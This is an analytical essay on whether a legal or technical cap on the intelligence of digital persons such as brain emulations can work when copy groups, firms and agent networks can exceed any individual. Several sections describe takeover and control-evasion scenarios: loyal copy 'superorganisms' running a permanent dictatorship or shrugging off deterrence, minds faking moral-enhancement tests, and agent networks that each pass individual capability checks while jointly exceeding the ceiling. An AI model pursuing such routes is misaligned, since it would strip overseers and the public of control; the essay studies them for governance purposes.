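# Capping the Intelligence of Individual Digital Minds When Firms and Groups Already Exceed Any Individual

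## What a cap on individual minds would be, and why groups raise a problem for it

A digital person is a mind that runs as software and that society treats as a person. The standard example is an emulation, or upload, which engineers would make by copying the workings of one particular human brain into a computer. Some writers think it would be unsafe to let digital people raise their own intelligence without limit. One remedy is an individual cap, a legal or technical ceiling on how capable any one digital person may become.

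A cap on individual minds raises a problem because groups can already do things no individual can, such as design aircraft or run a tax system. A digital person who may not become smarter might get the forbidden capability by hiring colleagues or making a thousand copies of themselves. One response is a group cap, a ceiling on the combined capability, size or computation of an organisation or other set of minds. That is much more demanding, since many ordinary firms might already exceed any ceiling low enough to matter.

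All of this concerns the future. Nobody has made a digital person, and no legislature has capped one.

### Digital persons and what they could do

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines a computer simulation of a specific person who reacts to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox just as the original would. He assumes that such people are conscious, have human rights and can do most jobs. The term "digital people" also covers minds quite unlike ours, as long as we could properly think of them as descendants of humanity.

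"Emulation" has a narrower meaning. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, and calls a model that only gives the same outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one.

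By that standard, the field is a long way from a human being. No method can yet record individual spikes from each neuron in even 90 percent of any animal's brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have its complete wiring diagram. They still cannot emulate its brain activity in a computer, as the neuroscience student Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a full map of its synapses as far beyond present technical and economic means.

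Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. Functional MRI, one of its main instruments, cannot resolve single neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues set such scans aside as too coarse for emulation. The project could therefore meet its goals without producing an upload. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* offers a guess that human emulation is a few decades away. Work on rules for such minds is therefore mostly about a possible later society, which is how Bostrom and Shulman (2023) frame it in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*.

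The main reason to plan for digital people is that being software would give them abilities no human has, the most important of which is copying. A set of digital persons copied from the same original is a copy group, and its members start out with the same memories and values. Karnofsky imagines someone making hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keeping the most successful one and copying it many times over. The economist Robin Hanson's post *Shulman On Superorgs* quotes a more ruthless version from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which an employer saves an emulation's state at its most productive moment, starts a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and deletes the copy afterward. The employer might also put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. This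 is a problem for an individual cap because each generation outperforms the one before without anyone editing a mind to make it more intelligent.

Digital persons could also run faster than biological ones, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster, according to Karnofsky. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, calculates that even a mind running only 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Minds that can separate out a skill could pass it to one another like a file. Digital minds might also merge closely enough to share thoughts or memories, and possibly become one mind.

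### Why anyone would want a cap

The motive for a cap is security. Courts, police and elections keep order, imperfectly, among people of roughly similar abilities. An emulation would keep the desires of the human it came from, including selfish ones. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI safety, points out that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's, and gives Stalin as an example. The usual restraints may stop working on a person like that who gains superhuman persuasion or can do a century of thinking in a year, so Dearnaley would forbid or closely control copying, speeding up, merging and self-upgrading. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds the worry that an uploaded human would be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, though it still counts such a mind as mostly aligned "in a sense". A cap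 is a blunt answer to these worries, but it has the advantage that nobody has to work out in advance which digital persons deserve trust.

It is less obvious what the ceiling would limit. It could apply to a mind's running speed, its hardware, changes to its structure, or its scores on some test of ability. A mind could stay within one of these limits while exceeding another, because there is more than one way to be more intelligent than a human.

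### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". The difference is like the one between humans and other animals, such as chimpanzees, which would not do algebra even if they had more time.

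A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is strongest at work that can be split into parts for different minds to do at the same time. Adding members or organising them better can improve it. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom requires such a system to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Current cognitive systems include today's companies, governments and scientific fields, so an ordinary firm does not qualify, even if it outperforms each of its employees.

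The yardstick for collective superintelligence is slightly odd because it compares a group with other groups, whereas a single mind has to outperform humans to count as superintelligent. Bostrom ties the group standard to the early twenty-first century, and remarks that present humanity might come close to collective superintelligence if measured against the Pleistocene. Firms pose a problem for a cap even though none counts as superintelligent under these definitions. A cap set near the human level would forbid individuals many abilities that fall short of superintelligence, and the objection from groups requires only that organisations can do things individuals can't.

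AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that they are, but "only in a limited sense". A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once because those jobs can be split into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, which is hard to dispute. The article also says that ten thousand average physicists in Einstein's place would "probably" have failed to invent general relativity, though this is a thought experiment.

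The three forms in Bostrom's chapter differ in what they can do directly, but he treats their indirect reach as the same because each could eventually build the others. Even if a large team of capped minds could not do a task that needs a single brilliant thinker, it might still be very good at the research that would produce such a thinker.

### The objection as an argument

Put in steps, the objection runs as follows.

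1. The individual cap exists to keep dangerous capability out of the hands of any one actor.
2. Groups of ordinary minds already have more capability than any individual.
3. Digital minds can form groups more cheaply than humans can, and bind them together more tightly.
4. So an individual cap leaves the danger in place unless a cap covers groups as well.

If "actor" in premise 1 means only a single mind, the cap works by definition and the objection does not arise. The argument therefore needs "actor" to include anything that can pursue a goal and do harm in the process, such as a firm, a state or a copy group. This broader reading seems fairer for a security measure, since a victim has little reason to care how many minds planned the attack.

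Sotala reports that James Bach argued a version of Premise 2 in 2010. Bach held that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than individual humans, and concluded that advanced AI would make organisations stronger without changing anything in kind. Sotala accepts part of this. Organisations can add people to gain parallel power, and practices such as peer review help them correct individual bias. But they can't gain serial speed, which they need when each step of a task depends on the last. They also lose efficiency as they grow, and small interest groups inside them can take control of their goals.

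Sotala's larger reply is that human organisations lack the co-operative advantages available to digital minds. This counters Bach, but it is also the best support for premise 3, because it implies that a firm of digital minds could be stronger than any existing firm. Sotala lists four of these advantages.

The simplest advantage of digital minds is that they can copy themselves very quickly, and the only cost is the hardware for the copy to run on. A human worker takes two or three decades to become productive, and by Sotala's figures American parents spend between $216,000 and $252,000 on a child's first 18 years.

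The next is what Sotala calls perfect co-operation. The economist Mancur Olson showed in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people struggle to achieve even goals they all share, because each member's contribution makes almost no difference and each is tempted to leave the work to others. Copies with a single goal might not have this problem. Sotala takes up Shulman's idea of a "superorganism", a group of copies whose members accept deletion so long as other copies survive.

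Digital minds could communicate better than people, partly because they can be copied. People misunderstand each other because the same word calls up different concepts in different heads, whereas copies would start with nearly the same concepts. They might also exchange far more information per second than speech allows. Finally, digital minds could transfer skills, so that once one had mastered something, all the others could have it too. In the extreme case, a whole population might rely on a few shared skill modules and learn little else for itself.

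Premise 3 is less secure than this list makes it look, at least for emulations. Sotala says that most of these advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and an emulation might be neither. Emulations might co-operate no better than present-day humans do, in which case mass copying could push their wages down to the cost of their hardware. An emulation that nobody knows how to edit would keep only the ability to be copied and whatever harmony copies have from sharing a past.

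Even copying is limited by the computing power available to run the copies. Sotala estimates that a digital mind which hijacked computers as successfully as the best malware authors of the time could run 12,000 copies of itself. This assumes a network of 350,000 machines, each a hundred times as powerful as a 2012 personal computer, for a total of about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, with each mind needing $10^{13}$. But that last figure is for a lean artificial mind. The estimate Sotala cites for running an upload in real time starts at $10^{18}$ operations per second, so the same network could not run even one. Premise 3 may well come true for emulations, but only when hardware is abundant, not as soon as the first upload is running.

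The three main positions on capping differ on these premises. People who would cap individuals and leave groups alone accept premise 1 but dispute premise 2. They can grant that a phone company does what no engineer could do alone, but deny that the cap is meant to prevent this kind of capability. People who would extend the cap to groups accept all three premises and therefore the conclusion.

People who would govern groups without capping them can agree that groups are more capable than individuals and that digital groups would be more capable still, but they reject premise 1. They think the danger is capability that nobody else can check, so they would tolerate a powerful organisation if it had powerful rivals and was subject to enforceable rules. But a single very intelligent digital person could also have rivals and live under rules, which raises the question of why individuals should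 be capped.

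## The case for capping individuals even though firms are smarter

Rivals and laws restrain firms at least some of the time. The case for capping individuals is that these restraints would fail against a single mind far more intelligent than everyone else, because it could easily outwit them. Dearnaley gives the most direct version of this case in *3. Uploading*. His reasons support a cap, though he does not propose one as such.

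### Gaps in ability

Dearnaley expects uploads to endanger each other as well as biological humans, because uploading would not make people care more about one another. He imagines someone who uploads early and raises their IQ to 1,000, then finds that a person with Stalin's morals has reached 10,000. Present legal systems can cope with people of ordinary ability, though not very well, since police in most places solve few crimes less serious than murder. Dearnaley thinks that people whose IQs differ by more than "maybe a factor of two or three" could share a society only under a trustworthy AI legal system at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. Otherwise, the smartest would take massive advantage of everyone else.

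Dearnaley's figure is hard to take literally, because an IQ score ranks someone against a population whose average is 100. A person who scores 200 does not have twice as much of anything as a person who scores 100. A score of 140 is also double a score of 70, and people with both scores live under the same laws today. Dearnaley's limit therefore starts at about the edge of the present human range, and he offers no evidence for putting it there rather than further out. But the case for a cap requires only the weaker claim that some gap is too wide for ordinary law to handle.

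*The Concept of Law*, by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, supports the weaker claim. michaelgheller reproduces part of the book in *Laws and Morals, by H.L.A. Hart*. Hart thought law rests partly on "approximate equality". People differ in strength and even more in intellect, but nobody is far enough ahead to dominate the rest for long "without cooperation". Everyone therefore has a reason to accept rules that bind themselves as well as others.

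A firm depends on the cooperation of its employees, suppliers and customers, and it loses its power if enough of them leave. Dictators depend on soldiers and police in much the same way. An enhanced mind that could do all of these people's work itself would not need anyone's consent. It would probably take a while to reach that point, though, because even a digital tyrant would need people to run the power stations and replace broken chips until machines could do those jobs.

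Dearnaley doesn't believe that a powerful digital person would be satisfied with a simulated palace full of simulated servants. People also want security, admiration and the ability to make others behave as they think right, and an upload may have biological relatives who want real palaces. He adds that dictators almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

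His argument supports a cap only until someone builds the AI legal system. If that system has ability $A$ and must be at least twice as smart as the smartest upload, the highest safe level for uploads is $A/2$, which rises as the system improves. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend a similar idea that they call the God Machine, a computer that would predict people's decisions and block only the morally atrocious ones. In both cases people would have to trust the machine with enormous power. Dearnaley thinks building such an AI would be very hard, but still easier than giving a human upload the same selflessness and persuading every other upload to accept the treatment. One commenter on the essay argues nearly the opposite, that researchers who could read and rewrite every part of an emulation might make it safer than an artificial neural network.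 The commenter admits that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on something close to a human. A cap appeals mainly because it requires neither breakthrough.

### More people able to do great harm

Dearnaley worries about one person pulling away from the rest. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu describe a danger that would remain even if everyone became smarter together. They write about drugs, implants and genetic changes for biological humans, but their reasoning carries over to software minds fairly easily. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the argument in five claims:

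1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or single people to harm millions.
3. In a huge population, some people will be immoral enough to want to do this, unless something improves human morals on a large scale.
4. Nobody can bring about that much moral improvement now or in the near future.
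5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until effective moral enhancement exists.

Harris attacks the first claim as "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that such a rescue requires a threat under way and a rescuer in the right place, whereas a driver in a busy town could kill several people on any day. They also think that deliberately releasing smallpox at every major airport could kill as many people as were saved by the ten-year World Health Organization programme that ended the disease, and much more quickly.

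Persson and Savulescu seem to have the better of this exchange. A person stays alive only while a great many conditions hold, and an attacker needs to remove only one. But Harris has a stronger point about defence. The review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* reports that he sees cognitive enhancement as the best protection against disaster. Enhanced defenders might well outnumber enhanced attackers, but they would still need to mount a defence before the damage is done, which is far from certain against a fast-spreading disease.

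The third claim best separates individuals from firms, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that one in a million of those able to cause a catastrophe would choose to do so, and that each decides independently. With $N$ such actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is $1-(1-10^{-6})^N$. That is about 0.02 percent for 200 actors, roughly the number of states in the world, and about 63 percent for a million. The one-in-a-million figure is made up, but the effect of raising $N$ does not depend on it much. Persson and Savulescu expect that "perhaps millions" of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century. Few organisations are large enough to attempt anything on that scale, so $N$ would stay fairly low if firms were left uncapped, but not if every digital person could become as capable as a large laboratory.

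The second claim, about the progress of science, is also a problem for this defence of the cap, because a research community of capped minds can advance science too. Once such a community had published a simple recipe for a weapon, a person of ordinary intelligence could follow it. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes Persson and Savulescu's fear that "a single satanic character" might soon be able to end all life. They thought that traditional cognitive enhancement alone could bring this about. An individual cap would therefore help only with attacks too difficult for anyone below the ceiling to carry out.

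Persson and Savulescu do not ask for a ban either. They say it would make little sense to put cognitive enhancement on hold, since smarter scientists may be needed to find ways to improve people's morals. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese argue that the original argument still leads to delay, and that delaying one kind of enhancement would delay the other. They propose giving cognitive enhancement first, under regulation, to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once safe and effective moral enhancement existed, members of the public could become smarter on condition that they also accepted moral enhancement.

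For digital persons, this would mean a licence instead of a fixed ceiling. Dearnaley suggests a similar control, under which an upload would agree to become better aligned before receiving an upgrade. The idea is attractive, but it requires a reliable way to test whether the moral treatment has worked, even on someone clever who wants to fake the result. The first-stage researchers must also be trustworthy, because they would become smarter before the treatment existed.

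### What holds firms back

The argument so far shows that a very capable individual could be dangerous, but not that firms are less dangerous. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, sets out the opposing view in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that corporations are already a kind of misaligned superintelligence, because they outperform individuals at a range of mental tasks and pursue profit, which is not the goal of humanity as a whole.

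The most detailed reply is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. It compares corporations with a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that would turn everything within reach, including people, into paper clips. An enhanced digital person would lack some of that machine's advantages. It would start with human desires, and if nobody knew how to edit emulations, it could not redesign its own thinking. But it might run much faster than any human, have a larger brain and gain a long lead over its rivals.

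The case for capping individuals depends on firms' limits lasting. Some of these limits come from being a group of any kind and would apply equally to a firm of digital persons, but others come from having human staff.

Firms are superhuman only at work that can be divided among many people, such as designing a passenger jet. More staff do not help much when one person has to hold the whole problem in mind. If a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than enter its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion, much as a crowd of players lost to Garry Kasparov at chess.

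That problem comes mostly from working in groups, although human staff make it worse because they have to put their thoughts into words. Dearnaley expects uploads to communicate at a good fraction of the bandwidth of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Nobody knows how much closer this would bring a team to being one large mind. A commenter on an AISafety.info article suggests that clever organisation might let many human-level minds emulate a greater one, but doesn't explain how.

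According to Arbital, business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. Corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive. A company's share price often falls when it does something stupid, which means outside investors could see the mistake its managers had just made. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can pool what many people know about the near future, but very few companies run them internally, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. There is no known way to pool judgement about strategy.

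A firm of digital persons could fix part of this by filling every seat on a committee with copies of its best strategist, who would no longer have to persuade anyone else. The firm would then be about as wise as its wisest member, but perhaps not much wiser. The best argument for capping individuals alone is that, if strategy does depend on the quality of one mind, limiting each member's intelligence also limits how well the firm can plan. However, Arbital's claim rests on general observation, and no one has ever tried to pool the judgement of a thousand copies.

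The cap might also keep a firm's plans understandable. Because humans devise their plans, corporations rarely do things that outsiders cannot follow, unless their researchers know something that nobody else does. A strongly superhuman strategist might use tactics that no human has imagined. Capped emulations would think in roughly human ways, so a competitor or regulator could work out what they were doing, given enough time.

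Adding members to a group does not speed up work that must be done one step at a time, but a group can work as fast as its members think. Human firms are slow because human brains are slow. If every employee ran a thousand times faster, the firm could do a century of planning in about five weeks, although it would still have to wait for factories and deliveries. A cap on intelligence that ignored running speed would allow this. If the cap also covered speed, the whole firm would have to keep to the permitted pace and might not have enough time for that much planning.

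Arbital's explanation for why firms barely improve their own thinking assumes human staff. A corporation's intelligence sits almost entirely in human brains, which it can't redesign, and its attempts to improve itself tend to end in bureaucracy. The post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* disputes even this. It quotes the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who objected that the brains in an organisation can't outgrow their skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post replies that organisations can also have warehouses of computers and pay for AI research. An AI company whose staff use its own models to develop better ones fits that description.

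A firm of digital persons could improve its staff directly, through the copying and selection that Shulman described. An individual cap would stop this improvement at the legal maximum. But most ordinary firms have only a few outstanding people, so a firm that could bring every employee up to that maximum would still be a much stronger competitor.

Human employees also have lives of their own, so they won't go to any lengths for their company, and they may refuse an order or leak it. If a corporation had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the greatest legal risk would receive only part of the benefit. Courts can punish directors personally, however much the crime benefited shareholders. In Arbital's view, some tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically toward the outside world, but even they consist of people who might object to being killed in pursuit of the company's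 goals.

None of this is certain to hold for a copy group. If its members were as willing to be deleted as those of Shulman's superorganism, a prison sentence for one of them would be a weak threat. Emulations of ordinary people might not feel that way, since each copy would inherit the original's wish to stay alive. But an employer would have an incentive to look for people whose copies would accept deletion, and would need to find only one.

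Any large corporation also has to deal with others its own size, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and the public, all made up of humans who think as fast as its own staff. Arbital contrasts this with an AI project that is two months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI begins to think much faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, the AI could do about 167 years' worth of human thinking in those two months.

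Whether a person or firm has equals depends on who else is around, and has little to do with being a firm. An enhanced person would have many equals if thousands of others were enhanced too. The first company staffed with fast digital persons would have none, because its competitors and regulators would still work at human speed. Supporters of the individual cap can keep treating firms as the safer case only if the cap also limits speed, or if several rival firms acquire digital staff at about the same time.

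## The case for extending the cap to copies, teams and firms

Even if a cap covered running speed as well as intelligence, so that no digital person could think better or faster than a gifted human, an employer could still run a million of them at once. People who would extend the cap to groups think that large numbers of capped minds, especially copies that trust each other completely, could recreate most of the danger the cap was meant to prevent.

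### Corporations as agents

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers thinks corporations are artificial intelligent creatures that already share the world with humans. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, starts from a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. Even a thermostat arguably meets this definition, but a corporation also has goals and plans. It holds knowledge, partly in databases and memos but mostly in the minds and skills of its staff. It can also own property, sign contracts and stand trial. Kuipers puts governments, churches and unions in the same "genus".

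Kuipers's best evidence that a large corporation is an agent separate from its members is that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. The firing resulted from a political struggle among senior managers, but Kuipers sees such struggles as the way a corporation decides, much as competing signals in a brain determine which neuron fires. A tiny company does what its owner wants, so he doesn't count it as a separate agent.

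If Kuipers is right, a law that caps only persons leaves out corporations, which control much of the world's wealth and can exist indefinitely. Some of them negotiate with governments as equals. They are also hard to hold to account, because they can split, merge, own one another and set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible. Kuipers contrasts them with human beings, whose number and identity are stable enough for the law to assign rights and duties to each. Digital persons would lose that stability as soon as they could copy themselves, and would then be about as hard to hold to account as corporations.

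Kuipers only partly supports the case for a group cap, though. He considers the risk of a robot takeover very small, and he wants corporations to behave more responsibly, not to become less capable. He also thinks that a corporation has no imagination of its own and depends on people like Jobs for it, which fits the view that limiting individuals limits the firm. But he argues that a corporation cannot feel guilt or shame either, so any moral restraint has to come from the humans inside it, and he can imagine automation ending in a financial firm with no humans at all, not even shareholders. If copies of one digital person staffed such a firm, its moral restraint would depend on whom the employer had chosen to copy.

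### How a superorganism would work

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives the most detailed account of a dangerous group whose members need not be smarter than humans. It starts with an employer who saves an emulation at its most productive moment, then runs a fresh copy for each short task and deletes it afterwards.

Running copies of a worker saved at peak productivity raises output because human output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and sleeping workers produce nothing. If a job lasts longer than the peak, one copy first learns what the job requires. The employer then saves that copy and starts each remaining part of the job from it. Shulman thinks using peak copies might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

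In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) accepts this part of the mechanism and expects short-lived copies to do most of the work in an economy of emulations. He puts the saving at a factor of two or three, but notes that these copies give up the chance to learn from their tasks. A saving of that size wouldn't justify a group cap by itself.

The employer can also get better workers by keeping only the copies that respond best to training. It could select in the same way among copies whose emulation software it has altered to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments are practical only if the employer can delete the failed copies and reuse their hardware. An individual cap would prevent such alterations from raising a copy's intelligence above the ceiling, but it would not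 forbid better teaching unless the law also limited how much a person may know.

A superorganism would differ most from an ordinary firm in loyalty. Every copy of a saved state starts with the same motives, so the employer can learn about all the copies by examining a few. It can put test copies through long psychological examinations and staged temptations, and watch directly how their software behaves. A human recruit tested this way may learn from the tests, but an employer of emulations can delete the test copies and hire others who don't remember the tests.

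Copies' values would still drift as they had different experiences. Members of a superorganism would therefore agree to be deleted after a limited time, and fresh copies of the tested state would replace them. Shulman concludes that any number of workers could share the same stable motives and cooperate even where no court could make them.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that loyalty would be so easy to secure. He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that is almost effortless to install in every copy. But values may be tangled up with the rest of a large mind, so that parts that adapt to different work also develop different values, and those differences may be hard to find and remove. Hanson points out that values are more unified within a brain than within a family or a species, and more within a firm than within a nation. Agents can also coordinate badly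 even when they all want the same thing.

The comparison with nations seems weak here, because no nation could ever return its citizens to an earlier state. A superorganism that deletes every copy before drift sets in does not have to detect much drift. But Hanson notes that there may be no easy way to combine what different copies have learned into one mind, so a group that keeps going back to a single saved version would innovate much less. The version with the best average performance might also be far worse at each job than a specialist. He adds that genes and culture have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so increasing loyalty further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

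A superorganism could get its specialists back by keeping a separate saved version for each occupation, all descended from the same person. It would then have to test each version for loyalty, because ten years in weapons research might leave someone with different values than ten years in accounting would. So the group would have to trade some loyalty for skill.

A loyal group can be dangerous even if it is unimaginative, because armies and police forces need obedience more than new ideas. Shulman imagines copies of a digital mind, all made from one tested state, filling a country's army, bureaucracy and police. There would be enough of them to watch everyone else very closely. They could enforce a liberal constitution, or a permanent dictatorship in which no officer ever changed sides.

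### Who would accept deletion

A superorganism needs an original whose copies will agree to be deleted, and Shulman believes that suitable people exist today. Some follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory and character, not personal identity. On this kind of view, replacing a copy with one made the night before is no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. A 2009 survey of philosophers included a question about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third leaned toward thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer toward thinking that the person dies. Shulman acknowledges that the question concerned a duplicate who replaces the original, not copies who exist side by side.

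Other people might accept deletion for a cause. Shulman's example is a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on with her life. He also argues that even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to train them to be unselfish among themselves. If A is about to be copied into B and C and cares equally about both, A's wishes are best served if B and C care equally about each other.

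Hanson expects something like this to become normal. In his scenario, when a short-lived copy ends, emulations think of it as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. They also trust the other copies of their original, whom he calls their clan, more than people today trust their families or even an identical twin.

### Why superorganisms might spread

Shulman thinks competition would make superorganisms common. Once mass copying had pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, a group with even a modest productivity advantage could outbid everyone else for that hardware, and emulations who insisted on staying alive could no longer afford to run. If one country banned superorganisms, a country that allowed them could soon overtake it, because an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks.

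Shulman also considers a confrontation between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whoever strikes first will destroy the other side, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. A 90 percent chance of dying would deter ordinary people from attacking. The members of a superorganism would regard the loss as little different from everyday deletion, provided that the group could rebuild. Recovering from a tenth of the original population takes about 3.3 doublings, so if captured industry let the available hardware double every three weeks, the attacker would return to full strength in about ten weeks. Nobody in this example is more intelligent than a human. Deterrence fails because of how the members feel about dying, which a cap on individual intelligence would not change.

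A strict group cap would have a drawback here too. Shulman thinks superorganisms could make treaties between distrustful countries much easier to enforce. Each country would contribute copies to a joint inspection team, and the team would regularly revert to its saved version so inspectors could not carry military secrets home.

Hanson replies that ordinary contracts and property rights could provide most of the gains from coordination more cheaply than shared values could. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations may be somewhat larger than today's, and he sees no reason to expect one to take over a civilisation.

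However, *The Age of Em* makes this less reassuring. Hanson assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so emulations can be improved only by a limited set of tweaks. His world is fairly close to one with a cap on intelligence but not on speed, since a typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human. Most wages go to the thousand most productive clans of copies, firms are larger and have bigger market shares, and shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics. Groups of copies end up with most of the power, even though no single superorganism is in charge. Biological humans live comfortably, but on the margins.

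Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) gives a reason to expect firms to become much larger, although it is explicitly about AI workers, not emulations. The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid making a new deal for every piece of work, which implies that a firm can grow as coordination inside it gets easier. Copies would coordinate very easily, and Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers.

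Patel also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best companies have not copied themselves and taken over every industry because nobody can duplicate their people or the culture those people have built together. A digital firm could copy an entire successful team and assign it to a thousand projects. Patel still doesn't think one firm would inevitably absorb the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans can become unrealistic unless market profits and losses correct them. He is only "25% sure" that his picture is roughly right.

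### Abilities that no single member has

A regulator could at least recognise a copy group, because its members share an original. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group that would be much harder to notice. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system's ability to do any task humans routinely do, may first appear in a network of narrower AI agents, none of which has it alone.

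Their example is a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which is good at reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and A combines the results into a summary. In the example, the four together can produce a report that none could produce alone.

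This shows only that a group can exceed its members, since a competent human analyst could write the same report alone. The worry is what happens when thousands of agents can find each other and trade skills across many kinds of work. Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to push developers toward such networks. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and use software to send each task to a suitable one. Shared standards that let agents communicate make these networks easier to build.

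Patchwork AGI could emerge without anyone intending it. A network might gain skills slowly, or its abilities might jump when someone introduced a better system for distributing tasks. It might not need a central coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that included humans as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own goals and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical work. They warn that there may be no clear moment when patchwork AGI arrives, and that people may not recognise it immediately.

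A cap on individual agents would not constrain such a network, because each agent in it would test under the ceiling. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards for the network itself, including limits that take effect when its capabilities grow too quickly.

The hypothesis fits digital persons less neatly than narrow AI agents. An upload would already have general intelligence, so a network of uploads would not need to assemble it from parts. But the uploads might combine their specialised skills into an ability far above the ceiling, for example in designing weapons, while each passed every individual test.

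### Superintelligence measured against groups

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence in a way that makes the number of minds almost irrelevant. An AGI is about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Specifically, it has to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do the work perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they might win by first building a superintelligence to solve the problem.

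Genewein and colleagues set the bar this high partly to avoid separating individuals from collectives. They allow that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. Anyone who wants a cap to prevent superintelligence in this sense has no reason to care whether one mind reaches the bar or a million reach it together.

If 20,000 experts work for ten years, they do 200,000 years of work. To match that in one year, a group of capped minds as good as the experts and no faster would need roughly 200,000 members, about the number of people Google employs. This assumes that the work divides perfectly, and much of it would not. Even so, for some problems the required workforce is no larger than that of an existing company.

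*From AGI to ASI* covers four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of AI, AI that improves AI, and the coordination of many agents. The last could work even if individual systems stopped improving. Current systems learn mainly from human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw data, which might hold each of them near human level. Genewein and colleagues think more copies, faster hardware and better organisation could still take groups far beyond that point. A cap on individual systems would deliberately impose a similar limit, and groups might get around it in the same way.

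The agents might form a group agent, an organisation with beliefs and goals that belong to no single member, or the intelligence might emerge from a market in which each agent pursued its own interests. Genewein and colleagues also describe a more centralised organisation whose chief executive could talk to every employee, so it would need far fewer layers of management than a human company.

However, they leave open how far copies of one model can specialize in different knowledge, even with different instructions. In their view, human groups owe their intelligence mainly to dividing the work among many people and having specialists who know different things. Copies can clearly divide the work. The uncertainty about how far they can specialize is close to Hanson's objection that copies of a single version would innovate less. A group of many different digital persons would have more variety,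 but it would lose the automatic loyalty that makes copies so worrying.

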